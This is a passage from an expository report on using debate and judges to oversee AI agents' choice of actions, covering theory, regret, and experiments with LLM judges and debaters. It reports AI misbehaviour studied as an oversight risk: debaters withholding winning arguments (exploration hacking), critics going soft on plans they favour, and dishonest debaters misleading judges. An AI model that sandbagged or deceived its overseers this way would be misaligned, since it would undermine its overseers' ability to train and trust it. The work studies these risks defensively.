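In an online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, Wei Dai pointed out that the passport exchange isn't a realistic example of good play, because Alice would be unlikely to raise the passport if she knew that Bob had a strong reply. Geoffrey Irving agreed that the example was too simple and suggested studying debates of two to four steps with more realistic counterarguments.

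### Changing answers, incomparable options and sequences

Suppose that after Bob names Bali, Alice says, "Wait, no…Hawaii!" Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, Bob should win even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debate stays short by following only one of the possible lines of argument, and a debater who switches lines concedes. A small experiment in their paper supports holding debaters to their answers. Two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, and the honest one won 88.9 percent of games when the dishonest one had to commit to a false answer in advance, compared with 74.4 percent when it didn't.

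The rule makes sense for training, since Alice can learn to open with Hawaii next time. It is less helpful to the traveller in this debate, who may end up in Bali instead of Hawaii. Someone using debate to make a single real decision might prefer to let debaters introduce new options, even if the debates take longer.

Other questions have answers that can't be clearly ranked. Alice may argue that nobody can answer with confidence because Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward Alice for admitting this if she can defend it. To rebut her, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that isn't opposed by an advantage of Alaska too different to compare with it. If Bali is cheaper and Alaska is quieter, and the judge has no way to trade money against quiet, Alice's admission stands. The judge has then learned that Bali is not clearly better, which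 is weaker than learning that Alaska is best.

Debate would be useless if debaters could always win by pleading ignorance. Developers would notice if debaters did this all the time, but they might not notice a debater that gave a confident answer when it should have pleaded ignorance.

An agent usually takes a series of actions, and it often has to see the result of one before choosing the next. For such tasks, Irving and colleagues call for one debate per action instead of one comparison among all the possible sequences. The judge then has to compare actions by their consequences. For example, backing up a database before changing it looks like a waste of time until a debater explains what happens if the change fails. In MONA, the training method based on the overseer's foresight, the overseer forecasts consequences alone. Debaters can help with these forecasts, but the judge still has to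 decide whose to believe.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines a debate-based safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. While the agent works, debaters would argue about each action it takes, for example whether it is the right next action for answering the research question, and developers would regularly retrain the agent on the verdicts. Since that is a yes-or-no question about one action, a better action comes up only if a debater mentions it as a reason to answer no.

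### When the judge's preferences run in a circle

The two-round argument assumes that some option is best, but a judge can have reasonable-looking preferences under which none is. For example, an office manager choosing among three meeting rooms might compare them in pairs and prefer the one that is better on at least two of price, location and size.

| Room | Rank on price | Rank on location | Rank on size |
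|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Birch | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cedar | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Birch beats Ash on location and size, Cedar beats Birch on price and size, and Ash beats Cedar on price and location. Whichever room Alice proposes, Bob can name one that the manager prefers, so the manager can't tell from Bob's win how good Alice's room was.

Irving and colleagues suggest ways to remove an unfair advantage for the debater who moves second, such as having both debaters speak at once or holding two debates with the roles swapped. These changes make the debate fair, but they can't make one of the three rooms the best.

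Christiano treats each comparison as a payoff, $C(a, a')$, which is positive when the judge prefers $a$ and negative when the judge prefers $a'$. If a system trained by playing against itself settles on a way of choosing, it will be the minimax equilibrium, which does as well as possible against the strongest opponent. In the example, the system proposes each room a third of the time. Against an opponent that does the same, any room is equally likely to win, lose or tie, so its expected payoff is zero. A fourth room that lost to all three would have an expected payoff of −1, so the system would never propose it.

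As Arbital presents Christiano's argument, no rival reliably outperforms an option chosen this way. Birch beats Ash directly, but Ash beats Cedar and Birch does not beat Cedar. Christiano thinks this is basically enough to make him happy with an AI system's behaviour. This standard is sensible for a judge with circular preferences, but using it means giving up on measuring regret. Regret requires a value for each room, and no set of values could produce these three preferences.

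### A rare mistake and 500 rivals

A judge whose values are consistent can still make circular judgments by mistake. Suppose the judge correctly prefers plan C to B and B to A, but wrongly prefers A to C because C relies on an unfamiliar technique. Each plan then loses to another, so Alice can lose even if she opens with the best one.

Such mistakes are more likely to exist when there are many options. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice proposes the best plan, there are 500 inferior rivals, and the judge independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly preferring each rival. The probability that the judge gets every comparison right is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent. There is about a 99 percent chance that at least one rival would fool the judge, and on average about five would. Bob needs only one of them to win, so the judge's rare mistakes can decide almost every debate when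 Bob chooses the comparison, just as an agent can exploit rare mistakes by searching for persuasive bad plans.

A 1 percent error rate is also optimistic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, after debate, one AI judge was accurate about 79 percent of the time and another about 90 percent.

The calculation assumes that Bob can find the rivals that would fool the judge. He can't if the judge's mistakes are random each time, because any inferior rival he names then wins only 1 percent of the time, however long he searches. Buhl and colleagues draw on this difference when they argue that random errors should cancel out during training, while systematic errors, such as those caused by human biases or emotions, should not. The calculation also assumes that the mistakes are independent. If they all have the same cause, such as forgetting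 that travellers need passports, a single reminder may correct them all.

Even occasional errors may do more harm than Buhl and colleagues expect. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who must work out the judge's standard from a series of verdicts, without ever seeing the right answers. Suppose the best learner would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge. If $k$ of the verdicts are corrupted, then on some problems every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, the rate of mistakes eventually falls to the rate of corruption, but in learning from debate it may never fall that far. This is a worst-case result, and learners might make fewer mistakes on a typical task.

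Later rounds of argument can repair some of the damage. When Bob names an inferior rival that would fool the judge, Alice can explain what is wrong with it. How much this helps depends on how often her explanation convinces the judge. The figures below continue the illustration with 500 rivals.

| Share of fooling rivals that Alice can expose | Remaining error per rival | Chance that at least one still fools the judge |
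|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 39% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 5% |

If each rebuttal works nine times out of ten, Bob still has a winning lie in about two debates out of five. Alice has to know why the rival proposal is worse and explain it within the limit, and the judge has to understand her. Bob can then reply with something misleading, which gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion is still switching sides at the end, the debate has not settled the question.

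Rewarding debaters only for winning can make things worse. A debater who expects to lose then has a reason to take risks, as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight. Some of those risks would be good, such as searching for a subtle but important argument, and others would be lies. Scoring the debaters on a scale, with one's gain equal to the other's loss, would penalise a gamble that lowered a debater's expected score. But the judge would then have to say how much better one plan was than the other, which brings back some of the difficulty of rating.

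The length limit may also favour the wrong plans. In the online discussion of Irving and colleagues' proposal, Dai imagined two AI systems competing to write software. A good design might take a long time to explain, while anyone can quickly show that a program is small and fast. The debaters would then focus on size and speed, even if the judge cared more about design. Irving accepted that debate favours answers that a short debate can settle, but said one could also call this a bias towards answers "that we can be confident of". He thought it mattered whether the bias would produce misleading answers or only less precise ones.

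### A better plan that nobody mentions

Rebuttals can correct a judge's view of the plans in a debate, but they can't tell the judge about a plan that neither debater names. If neither Alice nor Bob has thought of plan C, Alice opens with B, Bob can't offer a better plan, and the judge approves B. The regret is 2, all of it from missing candidates, and the debate looks the same as it would if C did not exist.

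Bob's ignorance can matter even when Alice knows about C. She would win by proposing C, but if she is sure he doesn't know about it, she would also expect to win with B. Wanting to win gives her a reason to propose C only to the extent that she thinks he might find it.

Debaters are usually trained as copies of the same model, so they will probably overlook many of the same plans. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other couldn't refute, and they suggest using the same model for both. An independently built rival might notice more of the plans that a copy would miss, but the two might be unevenly matched.

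Alice and Bob may also give the same answer, which the rules allow. Dai thought this was the most likely outcome if honesty was the best strategy. Irving replied that if both give the same true answer, whatever they say afterwards doesn't matter. He worried that debaters might want to tie even when their shared answer was slightly wrong. In the four-plan example, a debater who knew about C could break a tie at B and win, so the tie should not last as long as one of them tries C during training and the judge recognises that it is better.

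A debater might deliberately withhold a winning argument. Researchers call this exploration hacking, where a model in training avoids certain high-reward strategies because it doesn't want training to reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that doesn't use a good counterargument because it doesn't want people to know about it. A debater that gives up a win this way must care about something besides winning. *Adversarial collaboration*, an earlier proposal by Christiano on Arbital, raises a similar worry about a team of critics who might "go soft" on a plan they want the overseer to accept. His remedy is to make the reward for winning large enough to outweigh any such interest, which may be hard when nobody knows what that interest is.

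For this reason, Buhl and colleagues make their safety case depend on exploration guarantees, which they define as evidence that the models are not forgoing high reward from strategies they haven't explored. Their argument requires the debaters to be close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by switching strategies. Training can also stall at a point where small changes no longer help but a very different strategy would, and from the outside this can look like an equilibrium. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a model can even avoid particular strategies while its reward keeps rising.

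The paper lists several ideas for getting such evidence. Developers could train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. They could take many samples from a model they trust, keep the best, and use it to estimate how much the debater ought to have found. They could also look for signs of unexplored strategies in the model's internal workings.

Another idea is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her rewards don't fall much, this is some evidence that she was not holding back. In the four-plan example, a frozen Alice would keep proposing B, and a Bob who discovered C would begin to win. But if Bob has the same blind spot, or the same reason to keep quiet, the extra training won't reveal anything. He might also begin to win by finding one of the inferior rivals that fool the judge. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that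 more exploration doesn't necessarily lead to better results when the reward is unreliable.

They say they do not know how to get exploration guarantees, and call this a major gap in the safety case. They think exploration hacking is the main thing that could keep training from reaching the right equilibrium, but describe this view as mostly a hunch. They remain optimistic about the research, partly because it starts from a fairly precise question about forgone reward and doesn't require anyone to define scheming. Even a successful guarantee would cover only strategies that the debaters could have found and the judge would have rewarded. It would not show that the debaters had considered every plan in the option set.

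### Finding faults or offering a plan

Many systems called debate give the second AI system a narrower job than Bob's. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees one proposed answer and a critic's argument about it. This suits questions with a correct answer, because a proof with a fatal error fails whether or not anyone has a better one. But a plan with no errors can still be a poor choice when a better one is available.

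Suppose Alice proposes plan A, worth 4, and everything she says about it is true. A critic who may only point out faults has little to criticize, but a rival can propose C, the best plan. If Alice proposes C instead, the critic can still look for faults, since even the best plan will have some, and a nervous judge might reject it. The default then applies, which may be that nobody does anything. A rival, by contrast, has to propose a replacement for C, which Alice can then attack.

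In *Adversarial collaboration*, Christiano sets one team to produce a plan and another to persuade the overseer that it isn't good. If the critics can improve the plan at all, he writes, it wasn't the best. But clever critics may always find some improvement, so he suggests that the overseer should at some point accept a plan if they can't find serious problems in it, even if it could be improved. He also considers calling some debates a tie, where the overseer doesn't use the plan and the critics get no reward. He wants to discourage critics from winning through threats, emotional appeals or claims that a flaw is too subtle to explain.

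Experience with human debaters also favours letting both sides make a positive case. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019 on tricky physics questions. One debater defended the right answer and the other a worse one. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down misleadingly and then made statements that were individually true. Debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater presented a compelling case and the honest one could only attack it than when the honest debater built the case. The team therefore changed the format so that both debaters argued for their answers at the same time, and then both raised objections.

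Even after that change, a dishonest debater could exploit the team's rules, under which the judge assumed that an argument was correct if the opponent couldn't point out a flaw in it. The dishonest debater could present a very large argument with a small error somewhere inside, and the honest debater might know that something was wrong without being able to find it. A forty-page business case for plan A could protect it from criticism in the same way. A rival with plan C can instead ignore the forty pages and argue that C is better, although the judge may still believe the inflated estimate of A's value.

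Using a rival also has disadvantages. Making a plan usually takes more work than finding a fault in one, and the judge has to understand two plans. Each rival may also know things about its own plan that nobody else can check. Dai asked whether a company could choose between two suppliers by having them debate. A commenter replied that if one supplier claimed its product was made from baby unicorns, the other probably couldn't refute this, because it wouldn't know how its competitor made the product. The commenter noted that even if two AI systems start with the same public information, one could run a calculation that takes a lot of computing power before the debate and lie about the result.

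### What recent theory covers

Two theoretical papers from late 2026 give precise results about debate, but neither directly treats the choice among many actions. Lechner and colleagues begin with that problem, describing an AI system that must choose the desired action for the current state of the world, but their formal model has only two labels, 0 and 1. One debater proposes a label and the other argues for its opposite. Disproving one label therefore establishes the other, but this doesn't work with three or more options, since showing that Alaska is a poor choice doesn't make Bali the best.

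They also question whether the debaters should be opponents. In one problem they constructed, opposing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even when each uses the strategy with the best worst-case result, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The opponents can win and lose arguments without learning the judge's standard. But cooperating debaters would have no competitive reason to reveal a better plan, so this result doesn't show how to replace Bob when the problem is a hidden alternative.

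Li and colleagues, in the paper with the social science agent, also work with yes-or-no claims. Alice divides a claim into smaller ones. Bob offers no work of his own, but either disputes one of the smaller claims or objects that the whole claim is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick one at random from the two thirds and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a false statement, and he can improve his chances by repeating the process. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false statement is enough to overturn the majority, and he might have to check all 50 to find it. He can object instead that her case is too sensitive, and she then loses.

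The claim that a plan is the best of 501 has this weakness in an extreme form. If Alice divides it into 500 comparisons, a single false one overturns the claim, and checking one at random has only a 1 in 500 chance of finding the error. Bob could win by objecting that her case is too sensitive to a single error, even if her plan is the best. If he already knows a better plan, he can go straight to the false comparison. But the protocol's guarantee is for a Bob who may not know where the error is, and it would help Alice only if she could support her claim with a less sensitive argument, such as an upper limit on what any plan could achieve.

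## Experiments on judges and the candidates they are given

A rival can beat a weak plan only if it has thought of a better plan and the judge recognises that plan as better. Researchers can measure how often each condition fails by keeping every candidate and scoring them all afterwards.

### Five answers to a medical question

Ji and colleagues, whose agents often discarded right answers to medical questions, tested several ways of combining the answers of five copies of a language model, each of which had answered a multiple-choice question independently. A majority vote was right 41.1 percent of the time, compared with 39.9 percent for a single copy. In an open committee, the copies read one another's answers and replied again before a judge decided. This method was right 42.2 percent of the time but used more than twice as much text as the vote.

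At least one of the five original answers was right in about 55 percent of cases. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the committee's average regret was about 0.58. Roughly 0.45 of that came from missing candidates, because no agent had picked the right answer, and 0.13 from wrong selection. Missing candidates accounted for more than three times as much regret as wrong selection, even though the exam listed the right answer among the options. The proportions depend on the model and the difficulty of the exam, but an agent drawing up a business plan doesn't even have a list of options to pick from.

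To study selection separately, the researchers built a fixed stock of candidates for 16,278 questions from five test sets. A model answered each question at least 16 times, giving its reasoning each time. To vary the candidates, the researchers asked it to consider a different option in each request, though it could still choose another. They then drew five pools of eight candidates for each question. The same model judged each pool by reading the eight pieces of reasoning in random order, without seeing which answer each one supported, and ranking them.

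| How the answer was chosen | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 42.5% |
| Most common answer in the pool | 63.8% |
| Judge's top-ranked candidate | 69.0% |
| Votes weighted by the judge's ranking | about 70.9% |

The weighted vote gives more points to candidates the judge ranks higher. In one version, the eight places are worth 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1 points. If two candidates with the right answer come first and third, that answer gets 100 points. If five candidates share a wrong answer and fill the bottom five places, that answer gets 55, so the right answer wins even though fewer candidates gave it. The vote, the judge and the combination all used the same pools, so their results differ only because of how they select an answer.

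Voting is less useful for choosing actions, because it works only when several candidates give the same answer. Eight agents asked to reorganise a codebase will probably produce eight different plans, so no plan would get more votes than the others.

### Judges do worst where good candidates are rare

Ji and colleagues measured how often the judge ranked a correct candidate above an incorrect one from the same pool. Random guessing would do this half the time. The judge did worse than guessing on the questions where correct answers were rarest. Its reliability rose steeply as correct answers became more common, and was halfway to its highest level when about 15 percent of the candidates in the pool were correct.

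A pool with more right candidates might be easier to judge, so the researchers also tested pools with exactly two right and six wrong candidates. The same pattern appeared. They conclude that questions that get few right answers also tend to produce right and wrong reasoning that is hard to tell apart.

Generating more candidates to reduce regret is most needed when good candidates are rare, which is also when the judge is most likely to overlook one.

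An unreliable judge can still be better than a vote. When fewer than one in eight candidates in the stock were right, taking the judge's top choice beat voting by 6.0 percentage points, because voting then almost always picks a common mistake. When more than five in eight were right, the judge did 3.2 points worse than the vote. The judge's advantage also shrank as the pool grew, from 13.5 points with two candidates to zero with sixteen.

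The judge relied heavily on whether the reasoning supported the conclusion. In 713 pools where wrong candidates outnumbered right ones, it ranked the right candidate higher in 68 percent of comparisons when it saw the answers and the reasoning. When the researchers swapped the reasoning between candidates, the figure fell to 48 percent. Such a judge can catch a plan whose justification doesn't fit, but a mediocre plan with a coherent justification would pass this check.

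### Choosing among an agent's attempts

Developers can apply the same method to agents by running one several times on copies of a task and having a judge pick an attempt. The share of tasks with at least one successful attempt is the highest success rate that any choice among the attempts could achieve. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), which uses pools of eight proposed code changes per task, warns that this share is not a usable selection rule. Computing it requires the results of hidden tests, which the judge never sees.

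Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tested this kind of selection on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line jobs, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, used OSWorld, a set of everyday desktop tasks such as editing documents and changing settings. The table splits the failures into tasks that no attempt solved and tasks where the judge passed over a successful attempt.

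| Test and agents | Attempts per task | At least one succeeds | Selected attempt succeeds | No success to select | Success passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 | 5 | 92.1% | 86.5% | 7.9% | 5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, three models | 3 | 84.4% | 78.2% | 15.6% | 6.2% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5 | 4 | 74.7% | 66.5% | 25.3% | 8.2% |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 74.5% | 69.9% | 25.5% | 4.6% |
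| OSWorld, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | 4 | 79.1% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 7.5% |
| OSWorld, four models | 4 | 80.5% | 68.4% | 19.5% | 12.1% |

In every row, more failures came from having no correct candidate to choose than from choosing the wrong one. Some of the tasks without a correct candidate may have been impossible, but that explains few of the failures on Terminal-Bench. When Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts of all the agents on the public leaderboard, they found that 98.9 percent of the tasks had been solved at least once.

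In the two programming tests, the judge achieved less than half the improvement that a perfect judge would have. On Terminal-Bench, a single attempt succeeded 83.1 percent of the time. The judge raised this by 3.4 points, while a perfect judge would have raised it by 9.0. On SWE-bench, the judge added 2.1 points out of a possible 8.3. Choosing among all three models' attempts there scored only 1.4 points higher than using just Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8 percent.

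Weaker agents have more to gain from selection. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) gives figures for two small open models that made sixteen attempts at each SWE-bench task. For one model, a randomly chosen attempt succeeded on 22.6 percent of tasks, but at least one of the sixteen succeeded on 51.4 percent. For the other, the figures were 39.6 and 65.6 percent.

The OSWorld results show that a judge can make worse choices when given a better set of candidates. With two attempts each from GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the attempt the judge selected succeeded on 71.6 percent of tasks. Replacing one attempt from each model with one from Gemini 3 and one from the weaker GPT-5 Mini raised the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt by 1.4 points, but lowered the success rate of the selected attempt by 3.2 points.

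### How judges miss a good attempt

In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent must speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In an example from Kwok and colleagues, two attempts both produced a faster query. The first agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The second tested its query only on a database it had built itself, never on the real one. Only the first agent succeeded, but a judge scoring both attempts from 1 to 5 gave them the same score in 88 of 100 trials.

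The judge's written comments mentioned the difference but treated it as minor, and rounding the score to a whole number removed it. Kwok and colleagues therefore average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge model assigns to each. With this method and a 20-point scale, the successful attempt scored higher in 77 trials and lower in 23. The ties disappeared, but some became wrong verdicts, which the rounded scores had never produced.

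On OSWorld, the judge compares short accounts of what each attempt changed on the screen. A separate program writes these accounts from screenshots, so the judge doesn't rely on the agent's own report. With ten attempts by GPT-5 Mini, the attempt the judge selected succeeded 60.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 percent when the judge compared the screenshots directly. When an existing judge rated each attempt separately, the selected attempt succeeded 50.4 percent of the time, barely above the average attempt. This supports Christiano's view that comparing two options is easier than rating one.

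The written accounts introduced their own bias. Some agents finished a task in one step by running a program, which left little to describe. Others ran a program but then clicked around and overwrote its work. Their accounts were longer, and the judge sometimes preferred these failed attempts.

Some of the selection errors attributed to judges are scoring errors. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked at 159 tasks on which GPT-5 had succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. According to the official scoring program, the judge picked a successful attempt 78.4 percent of the time. But the program accepts only one predefined solution, so it rejected some good ones. After people inspected the judge's apparent mistakes, the figure rose to 92.8 percent.

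Later agents have passed this method's best result, 72.6 percent with ten attempts. *Agent Alpha* (2026) reports 77.3 percent on OSWorld for an agent that explores a branching tree of possible actions. That agent also uses a newer model, GPT-5.2, so the improvement can't all be credited to the search.

### Comparing the next action

Most of these judges choose among finished attempts, but an overseer usually has to judge an action before the agent takes it. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) comes closer to this. While a coding agent works, a small model picks steps that seem worth checking, samples alternative next actions and ranks them. It did this at 3.43 percent of steps, and the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 75.47 to 77.20 percent, or about nine more tasks in 500. Total cost rose by 9 percent. Checking every step cost much more and did not consistently help.

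A few well-chosen comparisons helped as much as constant checking, which is encouraging for an overseer with limited time. But the alternatives all start from the work the agent has already done. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that choosing the best action at each step can commit an agent to a difficult route when an easier one was available from the start.

Comparing whole attempts avoids this problem, but every attempt must start from the same state, which is hard to arrange when the attempts share a mailbox or shopping cart.

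### Debates about answers with a known truth

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether arguments help a judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had tested this in 2024 and found only small and inconsistent benefits from debate when the judge could see the same information as the debaters.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic built from the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The researchers tried five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge and scored each judge on how well it identified both correct and incorrect answers, so that it couldn't do well by approving everything.

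| Strong model and judge | Task | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

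In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of testing it. For example, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16 to 31 percent with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer could measure whether it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge checks what it says.

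Most of the benefit came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. Essentially all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. This suggests that further rounds may not correct a judge's mistakes. However, the models had not been trained to debate, and the critic had no rival answer to defend.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave its judges two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, one true and one false. Across five conditions, 507 people each picked a statement, read or joined a discussion, and picked again. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs about the general topic.

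Among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, who might be arguing for either statement, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is not a significant change. Debate clearly helped, but the final accuracy was still modest, since guessing would be right half the time.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When people judged individually and the researchers weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Having people discuss the debate in a group did not improve accuracy further.

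AI judges started much higher and gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that just missed statistical significance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Discussion among seven AI judges raised accuracy by 6 points when the panel mixed different models, but not when all seven were copies of one model. Panels tended to follow their majority whether or not it was right, much as the committee of medical agents did.

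### What carries over to choosing an action

These debate experiments mostly measure how well judges select among answers that the experimenters already know to be right or wrong. The people choosing between two statements always had the true one as an option, so none of their regret could come from a missing candidate. The judges of programs and puzzles saw only one answer. If a critic persuaded such a judge to reject a wrong program, the overseer avoided a mistake but still had no working program.

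The results apply to an overseer who wants to keep out unacceptable actions. A critic that notices more than the overseer can help, provided the overseer checks its claims, and one careful objection may be enough to reject an action. The results are much less informative about choosing between two acceptable plans, because an accuracy score counts a judge's mistakes but ignores how serious each one is. In the four-plan example, choosing B over C loses 2 and choosing A over C loses 5, but the score would count each as one mistake.

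Judging a plan also requires a forecast. A judge can test a program on an example or check a puzzle's answer against the rule, but whether a hiring plan will work depends on events that haven't happened.

None of these experiments has debaters defend their own rival plans and then scores what each plan achieves. The two-round argument, in which a rival exposes any plan but the best by naming a better one, therefore remains untested for actions. A simple experiment could use programming tasks. Two agents would each write a fix and argue before a judge who can't run the hidden tests, and then the experimenters would run the tests on both fixes. Pass-or-fail tests can't show which of two working fixes is better, so that comparison would require tasks with graded results.

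### Experiments that no expert proposed

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides eight such tasks in AI research, including choosing training data for a language model. The tasks measure how well a person or an AI model chooses experiments and learns from the results. The participant describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, carries it out. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor, and its final solution receives a score.

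The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt as the standard. On their scale, a deliberately simple solution scores 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1. The strongest AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its final scores averaged 1.14, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.31. (It declined one of the eight tasks, so its figures cover seven.)

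The model's higher scores show that better sequences of experiments were available within the same budget, so even the best expert had some regret. Someone who knew only the experts' results might have thought that expert had none. An older model, Claude Opus 5.0, averaged 1.29 when the researchers made it think for longer between experiments, so there was room for further improvement.

A pool of attempts can therefore give only a lower bound on regret. If $P$ is the set of attempts anyone has made and $X$ is the full option set, then $P$ is part of $X$, and for any attempt $a$

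$$\max_{x \in P} v(x) - v(a) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} v(x) - v(a).$$

Suppose an attempt on one task scores 0.60. The best expert scored 1, so the attempt's regret is at least 0.40. If a model later scores 1.14, this lower bound rises to 0.54, although the original attempt has not changed. Further attempts can raise the bound but never lower it, and we cannot tell from the pool how far the true regret lies above it.

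A theoretical ceiling on the score would give an upper bound, as in linear programming. The designers chose tasks whose best possible scores are far above what experts achieve, so the gap between the upper and lower bounds may be large on these tasks.

The lower bound also depends on fair measurement. An attempt counts as a forgone alternative only if the person could have made it with the same resources, so it matters that everyone had the same computing budget and coding agent. Random variation is another problem, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with low-noise scoring, but they had only a few experts per task, so the best human attempt could still have been better or worse by chance.

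More attempts of the same kind may still leave large parts of the option set unexplored. The researchers used an AI model to classify 540 of the AI-submitted solutions by originality. Most either tuned a known method or combined several, and none contained a newly invented component. The human submissions were similar, with 20 percent tuning a known method, 72 percent combining several and 8 percent changing a component. If the best solution to a task requires a new idea, we couldn't tell from either group's results how much they had missed.

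Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how much participants lost in each attempt by choosing the wrong solution. A participant usually produces several solutions and must name one as final, using scores on practice data that may not match scores on the final test. The weakest and strongest models lost little by choosing the wrong one, while those in between lost more. A small loss doesn't mean that a model did well, since it may have had only poor solutions to choose from.

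The tasks are still easier to judge than most real decisions, because participants can score a solution within minutes. When the researchers hid the scoring method and the practice data on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison also put the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the scores visible.

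An overseer who approves actions in advance needs to predict an experiment's result without running it. The researchers tested how well AI models could do this on 1,173 experiments, giving the models a description of each experiment and the earlier scores from the same attempt. Guessing that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.61, measured against the typical change between scores. Random variation alone would produce an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

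## Delegated project choice: approving when only the submitted plan is visible

Most of the judges in those experiments had several candidates to choose from. An overseer who sees only one plan can't compare it with others, but can announce in advance which plans will get approval. An agent that knows the rule may submit a different plan as a result. Economists call this problem delegated project choice, and *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) sets out the standard model. A principal, who corresponds to the overseer, lets an agent with different preferences pick a project. The principal can verify the characteristics of the chosen project but doesn't know which others were available.

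### A stricter rule can bring better mergers

The idea came from competition policy, as Armstrong and Vickers (2008) explain in an earlier version of the paper. A regulator decides which company mergers to allow. Each merger changes the firms' profits by $u$ and consumer welfare by $v$, which may be negative. If the regulator cares about the total, $u + v$, the obvious rule is to allow every merger that raises it, but the firm decides which merger to propose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm could merge with either of two rivals.

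| Merger | Profit gain ($u$) | Consumer gain ($v$) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Northern | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| With Southern | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Both mergers raise the total gain, so the regulator would approve either one. The firm proposes Northern because it earns more that way, and the regulator never hears about Southern. If the regulator instead blocks any merger that harms consumers, Northern fails and the firm proposes Southern. The total gain rises from 8 to 11, even though the regulator's new standard ignores profit. Armstrong and Vickers quote the economists Farrell and Katz, who plot profit to the east and consumer gains to the north. Since firms always push east, they write, "there is something to be said for someone adding a northerly force."

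If Northern is the only merger available, the regulator blocks it under the stricter standard and loses a gain of 8. The standard can also block far too many mergers. If mergers between competitors save only fixed costs, such as the rent on a second head office, they can only hurt consumers, by weakening competition. A consumer standard would then forbid all of them, including the ones that raise the total.

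### The permission set and the threshold

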